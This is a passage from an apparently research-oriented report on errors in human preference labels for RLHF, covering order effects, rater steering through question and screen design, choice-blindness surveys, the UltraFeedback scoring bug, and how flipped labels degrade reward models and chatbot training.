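Real datasets contain unevenly matched pairs, where order affects choices less, so b would have to be larger to produce the same gap. For example, if half the pairs were evenly matched and the other half differed by 3 points, with the better response equally likely to be in either position, b would need to be about 0.22.

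The same calculation for Copilot Arena gives a term of about 1.82 in favour of the top suggestion. The table shows how often people would choose response A for each size of order effect, first when A is slightly better than B and then when it is much better.

| A's score minus B's | Size of order effect | A chosen in the favoured position | A chosen in the other position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 55.7% | 49.3% |
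| 3 | 0.13 | 95.8% | 94.6% |
| 0.1 | 1.82 | 87.2% | 15.2% |
| 3 | 1.82 | 99.2% | 76.6% |

With the smaller effect, moving A changes its share by 6.5 points in the close pair but by only 1.2 points in the clear one. This also changes the winner of the close pair, because A falls below 50% in the worse position. The logistic curve is steepest at 50%, so the same order effect changes the probability most when the rater is undecided. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that order also affected GPT-4's judgments more, when it was used as a judge, if the two models it was comparing were closely matched. With the larger effect, A loses almost a quarter of the time in the worse position even in the clear pair.

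### What randomising the order fixes

Randomising the order gives each response an equal chance of appearing first. Suppose models X and Y write equally good answers and b is 0.13. X wins 53.2% of comparisons if its answers always come second and 50.6% if they come second 60% of the time. With random order, its expected share is 50%. The bias largely cancels across many labels, even if nobody knows why raters favour one position or notices that they do.

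If presentation order isn't randomised, the bias it causes can reach the reward model. A standard reward model scores each response separately, with no information about the order, so if X's answers always came second, training would link their extra wins to whatever distinguished X's writing, such as longer answers or more headings. The reward model would then favour those features wherever they appeared.

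Most pairs are labelled in only one order, and the rater may have picked the worse response because of its position. Randomising the order stops these errors from favouring one model, but they still make the labels less informative. With an order effect as large as Copilot Arena's, a response that is 0.1 points better would win 51.2% of randomly ordered comparisons, instead of 52.5% with no order effect. Detecting that smaller advantage reliably would take about four times as many labels.

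Order effects also make strong preferences look weaker. Cai and colleagues point out that averaging the results from both orders doesn't exactly recover the underlying scores. In the clear pair from the table, A's average share under the larger effect is 87.9%, which corresponds to a difference of about 2 points in an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, instead of 3. Under the smaller effect the estimate would be 2.99, so the problem is negligible if raters favor one position only as much as they appear to in HelpSteer2.

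A developer can avoid this distortion by estimating b along with the scores, if the data make it possible to tell the two apart. That isn't possible if X's answers always appear after Y's, because adding 0.13 to all of X's scores fits the labels exactly as well as setting b to 0.13. This problem is an extreme version of the uncertainty about HelpSteer2.

Showing some pairs in both orders solves the problem. So does a loop of comparisons, even if each pair appears in only one order. If A appears before B, B before C, and C before A, the log-odds that the second response wins each comparison add up to 3b, because the responses' scores cancel out. Many preference datasets have only two responses per prompt and so contain no such loops. The developer could still compare the models' average strength across prompts if it recorded which model wrote each response.

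Reversed pairs also allow a simple check that doesn't require knowing which response is better. If a rater's two answers are independent and b is the same for every pair, then:

(second chosen both times) / (first chosen both times) = e^(2b)

The difference in quality cancels out because it raises the second response's chances in one order and lowers them by the same amount in the other. If b is 0.13, the ratio is about 1.3. For an evenly matched pair, a rater would choose the second response both times 28% of the time and the first both times 22% of the time. The rater would therefore choose the same position both times in half of cases, even though order has only a small influence. A verdict that changes with the order is thus weak evidence of an order effect on its own. The developer has to check whether one position wins both times more often than the other. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), AI judges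 clearly favored the first position, choosing the first response both times in 15.0% of comparisons and the second both times in 4.2%.

Order can cause a separate problem when a developer trains a judge that reads both responses together. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes a judge trained on HH-RLHF pairs with the preferred response always in the same place. Its accuracy appeared to be 94.9%, but in 75.8% of pairs it chose the first response in both orders. With random order, its accuracy would have been between 57% and 65%, depending on how long it had trained.

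Trying to correct for human order effects can create the same problem. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) used Copilot Arena data but kept only the cases where users had accepted the second suggestion, because those who accepted the first might not have looked at the second. This is a sensible way to find users who probably compared the two, but it makes the second suggestion the winner in every record. A judge trained on those records in their original order could get every one right by always choosing the second suggestion.

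Shuffling the order of the responses within each pair before training, or including each pair in both orders, prevents a judge from learning to favor a position. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues included both orders when training their justification-writing model. But neither method removes an order effect from the human labels. If a rater chose a response because it came second, that response is still labeled the winner after the order is reversed.

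## Effects of question wording, screen design and recording errors

A labelling system can distort a preference label before or after the rater answers. The wording of the question, the information beside each response, the order of the responses and the form of the answer can all influence what the rater chooses. The stored label then accurately records a choice that the rater might not have made on a different screen. A recording error happens after the rater answers, when the system stores a different answer from the one the rater gave. Asking raters to confirm their labels could catch recording errors if the raters noticed them, but it would not remove the influence of the screen, because those labels match what the raters chose.

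### Steering choices in a driving game

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested how far they could steer people's choices in a simple driving game. A van crosses a grid towards a destination worth 50 points. Each move deducts one point on ordinary road and two on brick, a coin adds one, and hitting a sheep deducts 50 and ends the game. After learning the scoring, participants compared pairs of routes, most of them three moves long.

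People who fully understand the scoring can still disagree about which route is better. Suppose the destination is five moves from the start. Route A goes three moves the wrong way and ends on a coin, for a score of −2. Route B goes three moves towards the destination and scores −3. Someone who counts the points so far prefers A. But the van can finish with 46 points after B and only 41 after A, so someone who cares about good driving prefers B.

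Researchers designing a learning algorithm have to assume that people use some such rule. They most commonly assume that people compare the score so far, which amounts to the Bradley-Terry formula with each route's points in place of a response's score. An alternative is that people compare regret, the number of points a route gives up compared with the best possible play (5 for A, 0 for B). If people choose by regret and the algorithm is designed for points, its interpretation of their choices will be wrong. Researchers usually look for a more realistic assumption, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to change how people answer instead.

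In the first experiment, 124 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk each compared between 35 and 50 pairs of routes. One group saw each route's score so far, another saw each route's regret, and a control group saw only the routes. Nobody told participants to use the numbers.

The second experiment had ten people in each group. Two of the groups learned a rule and how to calculate the relevant quantity, then practised on 18 pairs, with feedback on the last 12. The final question also named the rule, for example by asking which path had the highest score so far, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the training from that of the wording.

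The third experiment varied only the question, with nine people in each group. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The other groups answered either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", meant to encourage counting points, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?", meant to encourage judging by regret.

| What the researchers changed | Intended rule | Choices that fit the rule: control group | Choices that fit the rule: steered group |
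|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on the screen | Score so far | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Numbers on the screen | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Score so far | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Only the question | Score so far | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Only the question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Displaying a number had a large effect even when people weren't told to use it. Developers couldn't copy this exactly, because the numbers came from the scoring rules the algorithm is supposed to learn. But a labelling screen could show a word count or an AI judge's score next to each response, and raters might well rely on that too.

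Participants taught to use the score so far followed that rule in three-quarters of their choices, but when asked how often they agreed with it, they averaged 4.2 on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). Those taught to use regret averaged 6.3. People will apparently apply a rule that they only half accept, and someone reading the stored choices couldn't tell whether they agreed with it.

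The effect of the question alone is much less certain. The ten-point rise for "better immediate outcomes" was statistically significant, but the test treated more than 400 choices in each group as independent when they came from nine people. If two of the nine had taken the question as an instruction to count points and the other seven had ignored it, the group would have reached about 65%. The question about decision-making had no detectable effect, perhaps because the control group already tended to judge routes that way.

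The researchers also excluded many participants, either for doing badly on a comprehension test or for preferring a route that hit a sheep to one that didn't. This removed 33 of the 60 people in the question experiment. In the training experiment, it removed nine of 19 people from the control group and from the group taught to count points, but only one of 11 from the group taught regret. Those left in each group may therefore have differed in more than their training.

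### Where the steering failed

A developer would usually have to train raters on examples and then give them different material to judge. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether such training carries over by teaching people a rule in the driving game and then having them compare routes in a spaceship game with different scoring. Training on the score so far transferred well, with 86.3% of choices fitting the rule, compared with 60.0% in the control group. Training on regret didn't transfer, with 72.6% of choices fitting the rule, compared with 72.9% in the control group.

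The researchers suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a second game tired people out. The regret group reported more difficulty focusing, but their average was only 2.4 on a seven-point scale, where 1 meant "very easy". They were also less confident that they could calculate regret (4.6 out of 7, against 6.0 in the other group), which seems a better explanation. People may find simple rules easier to apply to new material than good ones. The regret group agreed with their rule more than the other group did, but followed it no more often than people who had never heard of it.

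Another version of the question experiment added tunnels that sent the van to a random place, so a sensible decision to enter one could still have a bad result. One question was meant to make people judge decisions, and another, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to make them judge where the van ended up. Neither had a significant effect in the intended direction, and the second significantly shifted choices towards judging decisions. The researchers had drafted several questions and voted on which would work best, which suggests that intuition can be an unreliable way to choose a wording.

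Getting people to follow the assumed rule didn't always help the algorithm either. The researchers learned scoring rules from people's choices and checked how often a van driven by those rules did nearly as well as possible. Steering people toward the assumed rule usually improved this rate, but training them to count points lowered it. The problem was that comparing routes of equal length can't show whether moving loses or earns points. If a reward model adds the same amount to the value of every move, two three-move routes gain equally and the difference between them stays the same. A van whose learned rule rewards moving may never stop. Comparisons in which one route reaches the destination early can settle whether moving loses or earns points, and adding 50 artificial ones improved the results for every group.

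People in these experiments chose between routes in a game whose scoring they had just learned, but a chatbot answer has no such score. The difference between the two rules also matters less for chatbots, because most preference labels concern a single reply, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that the difference largely disappears when there is only one step. It could return if raters compared whole conversations. For example, they might have to decide whether a tutor who gives the answer straight away did better than one who leaves the student able to solve the next problem. The experiments make it plausible that the question would influence that decision, but we can't tell from them by how much.

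### Rating one response or comparing two

A more basic feature of the screen is whether it shows one response or two. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 people on a graduate computer science course judge chatbot responses from Anthropic's dataset both ways. The participants rated single responses from 1 to 5 and, at another time, compared the same responses in pairs, with the option of no preference. Two people judged each of the 720 pairs. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

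The ratings also imply a choice. Someone who gives one response a 4 and the other a 2 presumably prefers the first. The table compares these implied choices with the direct ones.

| Answers compared | Same | One had no preference | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person's ratings and direct choices | 60% | 28% | 12% |
| Two people's direct choices | 59% | 22% | 19% |
| Two people's ratings | 54% | 32% | 14% |

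Changing the format altered a person's answer about as often as asking someone else did. Outright reversals were less common, and many mismatches arose because a person gave two responses the same rating but picked a winner when they saw them together. The comparison may have revealed a small difference that the five-point scale was too coarse to show, or seeing the responses side by side may have encouraged people to find a winner.

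Dsouza and Kovatchev think the two formats may measure different things. They can't establish this from the overlap alone, because nobody repeated the task in the same format. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who repeated a task in the same format three days later chose the same side only 68% of the time, so ordinary inconsistency could account for much of the 40% mismatch between the two formats.

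The study is more useful as a test of the common belief that comparing is easier and produces better labels. Two raters agreed about equally well in either format. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement on the winner was 0.40 for direct comparisons and 0.38 for choices inferred from ratings. Agreement between raters doesn't measure accuracy, but if comparisons produced much better labels, raters would probably have agreed more when making them.

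Dsouza and Kovatchev also found that the pairs people disagreed on strongly in one format were mostly different from those they disagreed on strongly in the other. They conclude that the difficulty comes more from the task than from the responses. But with only two people rating each pair, one careless answer can easily produce a strong disagreement, so the overlap would be low even if some pairs really were harder. Developers often treat disagreement as a sign that a pair is ambiguous, but with two raters per pair that inference is unreliable in any format.

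### Knowing that the answers train an AI

Raters may also answer differently because they know what their answers are for. Treiman, Ho and Kool studied this in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024) and *Do people think fast or slow when training AI?* (2025). According to Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' summary of this work, people often adjust their answers when they believe a learning system will use them, and sometimes override their own judgement to teach the system a norm.

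This is unlike choice blindness, because someone who answers as a teacher knows what they chose and may have a good reason for it. A rater might enjoy a sarcastic reply and still mark it down because they don't want a chatbot to be sarcastic with everyone. That label is misleading if the developer asked which reply the rater would rather receive, but appropriate if the developer asked how a chatbot should behave.

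Paid raters usually know they are helping to train or test a model, but someone pressing thumbs-up during a conversation may just be pleased with the answer. A developer who pools their labels could be combining answers to different questions, even if both groups have the same tastes. Treiman and colleagues' results don't establish how large the difference would be for chatbot comparisons, but recording the source of each label would at least let a developer look for it.

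### Surveys that changed people's answers

Psychologists have also altered the answers people gave to questions about politics and morality, where people have more at stake than when they compare two chatbot replies.

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) gave 160 people in a Swedish park a two-page survey on a clipboard. About half rated their agreement with general moral principles, and the rest rated their agreement with statements on current issues such as government surveillance of email, from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). The statements on the first page were on a lightly glued slip of paper. When participants turned the page over, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed a new set of statements, some of which had the opposite meaning. The pen marks hadn't moved, so someone who had strongly agreed that surveillance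 should be forbidden now appeared to have strongly agreed that it should be permitted.

The experimenter then asked participants to read aloud three statements, two of which had been reversed, and explain their ratings. He also restated the position they now seemed to hold, to rule out misunderstanding. Participants immediately noticed 34% of the reversals in statements about principles and 49% in statements about current issues, and 69% of participants accepted at least one of their two reversals. Those who objected generally assumed they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale.

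Participants caught more reversals when their ratings were more extreme, but they still missed 31% of those where they had marked 1 or 9. Politically active participants did better on current issues, but people who described their moral opinions in general as strong did not. These results are a reason to be careful about using raters' confidence to decide which records need checking.

Three readers who didn't know the original ratings read transcripts of the participants' arguments and placed each argument on the nine-point scale. Their placements correlated at 0.71 with the false position for reversals that participants had accepted, and at 0.59 with the real position for unaltered answers. When participants accepted a reversal, they tended to defend the opposite view about as strongly as they had held their own. Of all participants, 53% argued clearly for the reverse of their original view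 at least once.

The method also shows that a record can become wrong even if nobody changes the answer. Suppose raters in a safety test mark the more harmful of two responses, and a program later treats the marked response as the preferred one. Every label is then reversed, even though every click was stored correctly. If the raters were shown their selections labeled as preferences, some might object, but others would explain persuasively why the more harmful response was better.

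In the voter study, *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) altered enough answers to change the overall result. During the 2010 Swedish election campaign, they asked people how they intended to vote and had them mark their views on 12 issues that divided the left and right coalitions. While each person in the main group of 113 filled in the form, the experimenter secretly completed a second one that favoured the other coalition, then stuck it over the original. He altered an average of 6.8 answers per person.

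Participants explained about four of their altered answers each and corrected 22% of them. Almost half corrected none, and only one person suspected a trick. The experimenter then laid a coloured template over the form and added up the answers with the participant. Because people had corrected so few answers, the total still favoured the wrong side for 92% of participants, and all of them accepted it as their own. Having accepted the answers, they had good reason to accept the total, since they could see that the addition was right.

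A chatbot might likewise summarise users' apparent tastes and ask them to confirm. High agreement wouldn't be enough to show that the summaries are right.

The false total also affected how people said they would vote. On a 100-millimetre line running from one coalition to the other, voting intentions moved an average of 15.9 mm towards the false result, compared with 1.7 mm towards the true result in a control group of 47. The researchers report that 48% of participants were willing to consider changing sides, a generous count because it includes 12% who were undecided both before and after. About 10% switched sides, 19% went from a preference to undecided, and 6% went from undecided to a preference.

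The shift in voting intentions may not be general. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, a 2017 study in Argentina, found no change in voting intentions. People were less confident in altered answers even when they hadn't noticed the alteration, which fits other evidence that a missed swap can leave some trace. In the United States, *Depolarizing American voters* found that false feedback about survey answers made people see themselves as more open to the opposing candidate, "at least momentarily". None of this shows that a false record has a lasting effect.

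### The UltraFeedback scoring bug

A real recording fault occurred in UltraFeedback, a public dataset that developers have used to train many open chatbots. It contains about 64,000 prompts with four responses each. Its labels came from a model, so no rater could have caught the mistake. *UltraFeedback* (2023) describes how GPT-4 scored the responses on several qualities and wrote a critique of each with an overall score. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) explains how a widely used version turned the scores into preference labels. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one, and a random pick from the other three became the rejected one. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, trained its Zephyr chatbot on this version.

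Argilla, which makes software for inspecting and labelling data, found the fault by sorting the chosen responses from the highest score down and reading some of them. Those at the top were often poor. GPT-4's critiques of them were very negative, but their overall score was usually 10, the maximum. Argilla identified hundreds of such cases, reported the bug to the dataset's creators, and later found that it affected about 2,000 examples.

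A false 10 is about the worst error this procedure could have. Because the highest-scoring response is always chosen, a bad response with a false 10 will beat three better ones unless another response also has a 10. The reward model then learns to prefer it to a response that is probably better. Argilla could detect the error from the written critiques, much as a rater's justification can reveal that someone has reversed a label. If the dataset had contained only "chosen" and "rejected" labels, Argilla would have had to notice that the chosen response was worse.

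Even if each of the 2,000 faulty examples came from a different prompt and changed its winner, the bug would have affected only about 3% of the prompts. Wu writes that the bug caused corrected ratings to select a different winner in nearly half of all examples, but Argilla's own account doesn't support this. Instead of waiting for the faulty overall scores to be repaired, Argilla switched to the average of GPT-4's separate scores for each quality. This new method picked a different response in about 50% of cases, and nearly all of that difference must come from the change of method.

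Both methods use GPT-4's opinions of the same four responses, and neither is obviously a mistake. If each method picked one of the four at random, they would disagree 75% of the time, so their 50% disagreement rate is high, although many of those cases may involve responses of nearly equal quality. A chatbot that Argilla trained on the new labels did better than Zephyr on the AlpacaEval benchmark. This doesn't show that averaging is better, because the new labels also avoided the faulty scores. Argilla left open which method would work better once the scores were fixed.

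*Helpful or Safe?* makes a related criticism of the dataset. The dataset has separate scores for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following, and a formula must combine them into a single label. When the more helpful answer is also the less safe one, the formula determines which quality matters more. The final label shows only which response won.

### Whether developers should influence raters on purpose

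Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think developers should use screen design and training for the people making the choices to improve the data. A learning algorithm infers what people want by assuming something about how they choose, and no assumption fits everyone. If developers can persuade people to choose in the way the algorithm assumes, it will infer their preferences more accurately. The researchers say this changes only how people express what they want, not what they want. They also suggest collecting separate datasets in which people judge by different rules. When people judge outcomes, their answers show that winning a lottery is better than losing. When they judge decisions, their answers show that buying the ticket was a bad idea. An algorithm could learn both if each answer were labeled with the rule used.

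In the game, the researchers had taught everyone the scoring, so they could compare what the algorithm learned with the right answer. Chatbot labelling has no equivalent scoring for, say, a good conversation about grief. If a new question makes raters prefer shorter, more practical replies, the developer can't easily tell whether the question helped them express an existing preference or gave them a new one. Wu thinks that the way developers ask for preferences partly creates them, and that the resulting errors follow a pattern, so collecting more labels won't average them out.

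Influencing raters also makes it harder to test whether a model of human choice is accurate. Normally, if the model predicts people's labels well, that is some evidence that it describes them. But if a developer has taught raters to follow the model, a good fit may only show that they learned to do so. Labels from the participants who counted points even though they half disagreed with the rule would have seemed to strongly support an algorithm that assumes people count points.

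But developers can't avoid influencing raters altogether. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose "Which path do you prefer?" as the least leading question, and 70% of the answers to it fitted regret while 55% fitted the score so far. People still answer a plain question according to how they interpret it, and in PluriHarms even rewording a prompt could change how harmful people thought it was. Wu suggests, among other things, having raters commit to explicit criteria before they choose, which would surely influence their choices too.

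Whether the influence is acceptable depends mostly on what the developer says the labels represent. If raters are extending the designers' judgement, in Coyne's terms, the data is meant to contain the designers' assumptions. Guidelines like NVIDIA's for HelpSteer2 are fine as long as nobody presents the resulting labels as what the public likes. If the labels are supposed to show what a community thinks, training raters with such guidelines would partly replace the community's priorities with the developer's.

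I find the case for deliberately influencing raters convincing when they know the rule they are applying and the developer keeps the exact question with the labels. The case is much weaker when the aim is to make awkward answers fit the algorithm. The driving-game experiments were mostly open about the rule, at least in training, where participants learned it by name and practised it.

None of this research documents anyone covertly steering raters in a real labelling project. The swaps in the surveys and in Wu's study were experiments, and the survey researchers explained the trick to all their participants afterwards. The practical precedent Wu cites, the UltraFeedback bug, was an accidental error in machine-generated scores. The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because few raters would notice an altered record and outsiders rarely see the screens raters use. Still, the documented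 ways developers influence raters are open, such as written guidelines, training sessions and rating scales with no option for a tie.

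## What altered labels do to a reward model

A reward model learns from many labels, so it can still rank responses correctly when a fair number of those labels are wrong. Wrong labels shrink the differences between scores long before they change which response scores higher. The harm they do therefore depends on which labels are wrong and whether the size of those differences matters.

### How flipped labels change the scores

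Suppose raters prefer response A to response B with probability p. A fault then flips a random share e of the labels, swapping "chosen" and "rejected". A stored label favours A if the rater chose A and the fault left the label alone, or if the rater chose B and the fault flipped it:

recorded probability = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = (1 − 2e)p + e

If p is 0.8 and the fault flips 10% of the labels, A wins 74% of the stored comparisons instead of 80%. In the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two scores equals the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), so the difference that best fits the labels falls from 1.39 to 1.05. It falls to half its original value when about 22% of the labels are flipped, and to 0.49 at 30%.

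| True probability | Score difference, no flips | 10% flips | 30% flips | 50% flips | Flips that halve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0 | 24.7% |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 1.05 | 0.49 | 0 | 22.2% |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 1.82 | 0.75 | 0 | 15.2% |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 2.11 | 0.83 | 0 | 8.3% |

Subtracting a half from both sides of the formula shows why the ranking survives:

recorded probability − 0.5 = (1 − 2e)(p − 0.5)

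As long as e, the share of labels reversed, is below 50%, a response that wins most of the true comparisons also wins most of the stored ones. At 50%, each response in a pair is equally likely to win a stored comparison, and above that the reward model would learn the ranking backwards. A software fault that reversed 2% of labels would lower a reward difference of 1.39 to 1.31 without changing the ranking.

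This arithmetic assumes unlimited labels. With a limited number, a smaller lead is harder to tell from chance. For close pairs, the number of labels needed grows with 1/(1 − 2e)². A developer would need about 1.6 times as many labels at 10% flips as with no flips, about six times as many at 30% and 25 times as many at 40%. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) similarly concludes that a family of training methods needs significantly more data when the error rate is high or the good and bad responses are hard to separate.

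Given enough data, though, a model can learn even when many of its labels are wrong. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a simulation with 300,000 labels drawn at random from a Bradley-Terry model, so that 33.6% of them differed from what a perfectly consistent rater would have given. Performance still followed the same kind of curve as with perfect labels, but fit it slightly less closely.

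### Flipping labels in HH-RLHF

Wu tested the effect of flipped labels using HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset that also supplied the pairs for the swap experiment. Wu randomly flipped 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the 160,800 training labels and trained reward models on the result. Wu trained DeBERTa-v3-base, a small model with 86 million parameters, five times at each flip rate, and Gemma-2-2B, which has about two billion parameters, three times. Wu then tested how often the models picked the labelled winner in 8,552 other pairs, whose labels were unchanged.

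DeBERTa's average reward margin halved when 16.3% of the labels were flipped, and Gemma's halved at 32.6%. DeBERTa's accuracy fell much more slowly. It dropped by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels flipped, 2.5 at 20%, 4.5 at 30% and 17.4 at 50%, where it was no better than chance.

DeBERTa's halving point fits the table above, but Gemma's doesn't. If a model's scores matched the recorded probabilities exactly, its margins would halve by the time 25% of the labels were flipped, however close the pairs were. Gemma's result therefore probably reflects how that model learned in a single pass through the data. Wu suggests that larger models may withstand flips better, but the two models also differ in design and training settings.

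An earlier experiment gives little support for the idea that larger reward models tolerate flipped labels better. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped labels in four datasets, including HH-RLHF. With 30% of the HH-RLHF labels flipped, a model with 350 million parameters kept 88.6% of its best accuracy and one with a billion kept 90.1%, but Llama 2 7B kept only 78.9%. The chat version of Llama 2 7B kept 92.7%, but its training had already included part of HH-RLHF.

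Shen and colleagues describe reward models as largely unaffected until 30% to 40% of labels are flipped. That seems too favorable a description of Llama 2 7B. If its best accuracy was 70%, keeping 78.9% of that would leave 55%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Wu's 4.5-point drop also looks larger relative to DeBERTa's margin over chance. With unflipped labels, the model scored only about 17 points above chance, so flipping 30% of the labels removed roughly a quarter of that margin.

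More recent evidence from a larger model also shows a gradual decline. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on HelpSteer2 after replacing some labels with random ones. Accuracy on RewardBench fell from 84.3% to 80.4% with a quarter of the labels randomised, 75.7% with half and 53.2% with all of them. Randomising labels does less damage than flipping them because some random labels are right by chance. For a choice between two responses, randomising half the labels is the same as flipping a quarter.

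### Whether smaller margins do any harm

If every score halved, the average margin would halve too, but the reward model would rank every pair as before. Whether the smaller margin matters depends on how the developer uses the scores. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that only the order of the scores matters when they are used to pick the best of several responses.

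Reinforcement learning also uses the size of the scores. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that training is slow when the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses a chatbot is likely to write, even if it ranks them perfectly. They measure the spread of the scores by their variance. Halving every score quarters the variance, which raises their lower bound on training time by about 60%.

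But as Razin and colleagues point out, developers commonly normalise scores, which removes differences in scale. Training also usually subtracts a penalty for drifting too far from the original chatbot. Halving the scores has the same effect on the balance between scores and penalty as doubling the penalty, so developers can compensate by lowering the penalty.

The clean margins may also have been too large. In one test, Shen and colleagues measured calibration error, the gap between a model's stated probabilities and how often it is right. On UltraFeedback, this error fell from 0.183 with no added flips to 0.086 with 30%. The original model was apparently overconfident, so part of the loss of margin was an improvement.

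Rescaling can't undo everything, though, because flips shrink large differences more than small ones. At 30% flips, no response can win more than 70% of the stored comparisons. In the table above, the difference for a 99% preference is 11 times as large as for a 60% preference without flips, but only about five times as large at 30% flips. A reward model trained on those labels would have more trouble telling a terrible answer from a slightly worse one.

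With 10% of the labels flipped, Wu's model also picked a different winner than the clean model did in 11.3% of test pairs. Its accuracy barely changed because about 6.1% of pairs went from right to wrong while 5.2% went from wrong to right. Two clean models trained from different random starting points would also disagree on some pairs, so the flips probably didn't cause all of the disagreement.

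Wu warns that a developer who monitors only accuracy would miss a 0.9-point drop. That is right if the test labels are sound, but if the same fault also flipped 10% of them, measured accuracy would fall by about four points, from roughly 67% to 63%. A developer could notice this drop by comparing the new labels with earlier batches, but might reasonably attribute it to harder questions.

Statistical tests on margins or individual verdicts are more sensitive. One test Wu tried reliably detected flips in 10% of labels by comparing several training runs. But these tests need a reference model that the developer knows is clean, and a developer with an undiscovered fault may not have one.

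### Picking the best of 64 responses

Wu also tested whether flips lead to worse responses. For each of 200 prompts, another model wrote 64 candidate responses. A reward model scored them, and Wu picked the highest-scoring response among the first 1, 2, 4 and so on, up to all 64. The clean reward model then judged each selected response.

Using the reward model trained on unaltered labels to choose from 64 responses raised the judge's score by 0.335. With the model trained on labels of which half were flipped, the gain was about zero, so its selections were no better than random. Yet the scores it gave its own selections kept rising as the number of candidates grew, which Wu describes as an illusion of optimisation.

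The gain should vanish at 50% flips, because the labels then contain no information about which response is better. The scores rise because the highest-scoring response is selected. If the scores were random numbers from a bell curve, the highest of 64 would average about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, while a single score would average the mean itself. A developer should not treat rising scores from any reward model as evidence of better responses.

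The choice of judge also biases the test in favor of the clean model, because both were trained on the same labels. The test measures how far each model departs from the clean one, so it can't establish that people would like the selected responses more.

Even the clean model tended to give longer responses higher scores, with a correlation of 0.16. More worryingly, at 50% flips the scores were tiny but their order followed length more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.39. This tendency must come from the starting model or the training process rather than the labels, because after random flips at that rate, longer responses win only about half the time. If a developer then normalised the scores, these small differences would grow, and reinforcement learning could reward the chatbot for writing at length.

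Wu didn't run full reinforcement learning. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found that training a chatbot on flipped labels can do much more damage than accuracy suggests. The study used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chatbot on preference labels without a separate reward model. On HH Golden, a dataset whose preferred and rejected responses come from noticeably different sources, flipping 10% of labels lowered accuracy only from 98.9% to 93.5%, but the chatbot's win rate against its own starting version fell from 87% to 34%.

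The same experiment on UltraFeedback had a less consistent result. Ordinary DPO's accuracy fell steadily from 68% to 52% as the share of flipped labels rose to 40%, but its win rate fell from 67% to 56% at 20% flips, then rose to 64%. An AI judge decided these wins, and a flipped label may matter less when the two responses are similar. The results are a good reason to test the finished chatbot as well as the reward model, but they don't show how much damage flipped labels do in general.

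### Flipping close pairs and clear pairs

People seem more likely to miss a swap when their preference is weak, so real errors probably aren't random. Wu therefore compared the effects of flipping labels on the 30% of pairs with the lowest margins and on the 30% with the highest. In HH-RLHF, a close pair might be two clarifying questions about a running routine, and a clear one might be a refusal to give out a singer's home address and a reply that provides it.

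Flipping the low-margin pairs nearly destroyed the signal in both reward models, while flipping the high-margin pairs left it largely intact. DeBERTa picked a different winner than the model trained on unaltered labels did in 40% of test pairs after the low-margin flips, 23% after the high-margin flips, and 20% after random flips of 30% of the labels.

Wu's explanation is that close pairs contribute more to what a reward model learns, which is true of correctly labelled pairs but not of flipped ones. The training push from a label is one minus the probability the model gives to the recorded choice, so it is 0.45 for a pair at 55% and 0.05 for a pair at 95%. Flipping the labels changes these pushes to 0.55 and 0.95 in the wrong direction, so a wrong label does much more harm on the clear pair.

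How Wu measured closeness matters, but the description doesn't specify which model supplied the margins or whether they kept their sign. "Lowest margin" could mean the smallest difference in either direction, or the most negative margin, which would select pairs where the model scores the rejected response higher. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) avoids this ambiguity by stating that it flips the pairs with the smallest absolute difference.

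The table applies both readings to ten invented pairs and gives the average margin that the labels support, measured with a clean model.

| Reading of "lowest margin" | Margins of the ten pairs | No flips | Flip the lowest three | Flip the highest three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest difference | Three at 0.2, four at 1, three at 3 | 1.36 | 1.24 | −0.44 |
| Most negative margin | Three at −1, four at 1, three at 3 | 1.00 | 1.60 | −0.80 |

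On either reading, flipping the highest-margin pairs should do the most harm, which is the opposite of Wu's result.

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF and averaged the margin by which they scored the preferred response above the rejected one in each pair. About a quarter of pairs had a negative average, meaning that the models scored the rejected response higher on average even after training on the label. In a separate set, GPT-4's choice matched the original label on only 16% of the 500 pairs with the lowest margins, compared with 54% of pairs with margins near zero and 96% of the 500 with the highest.

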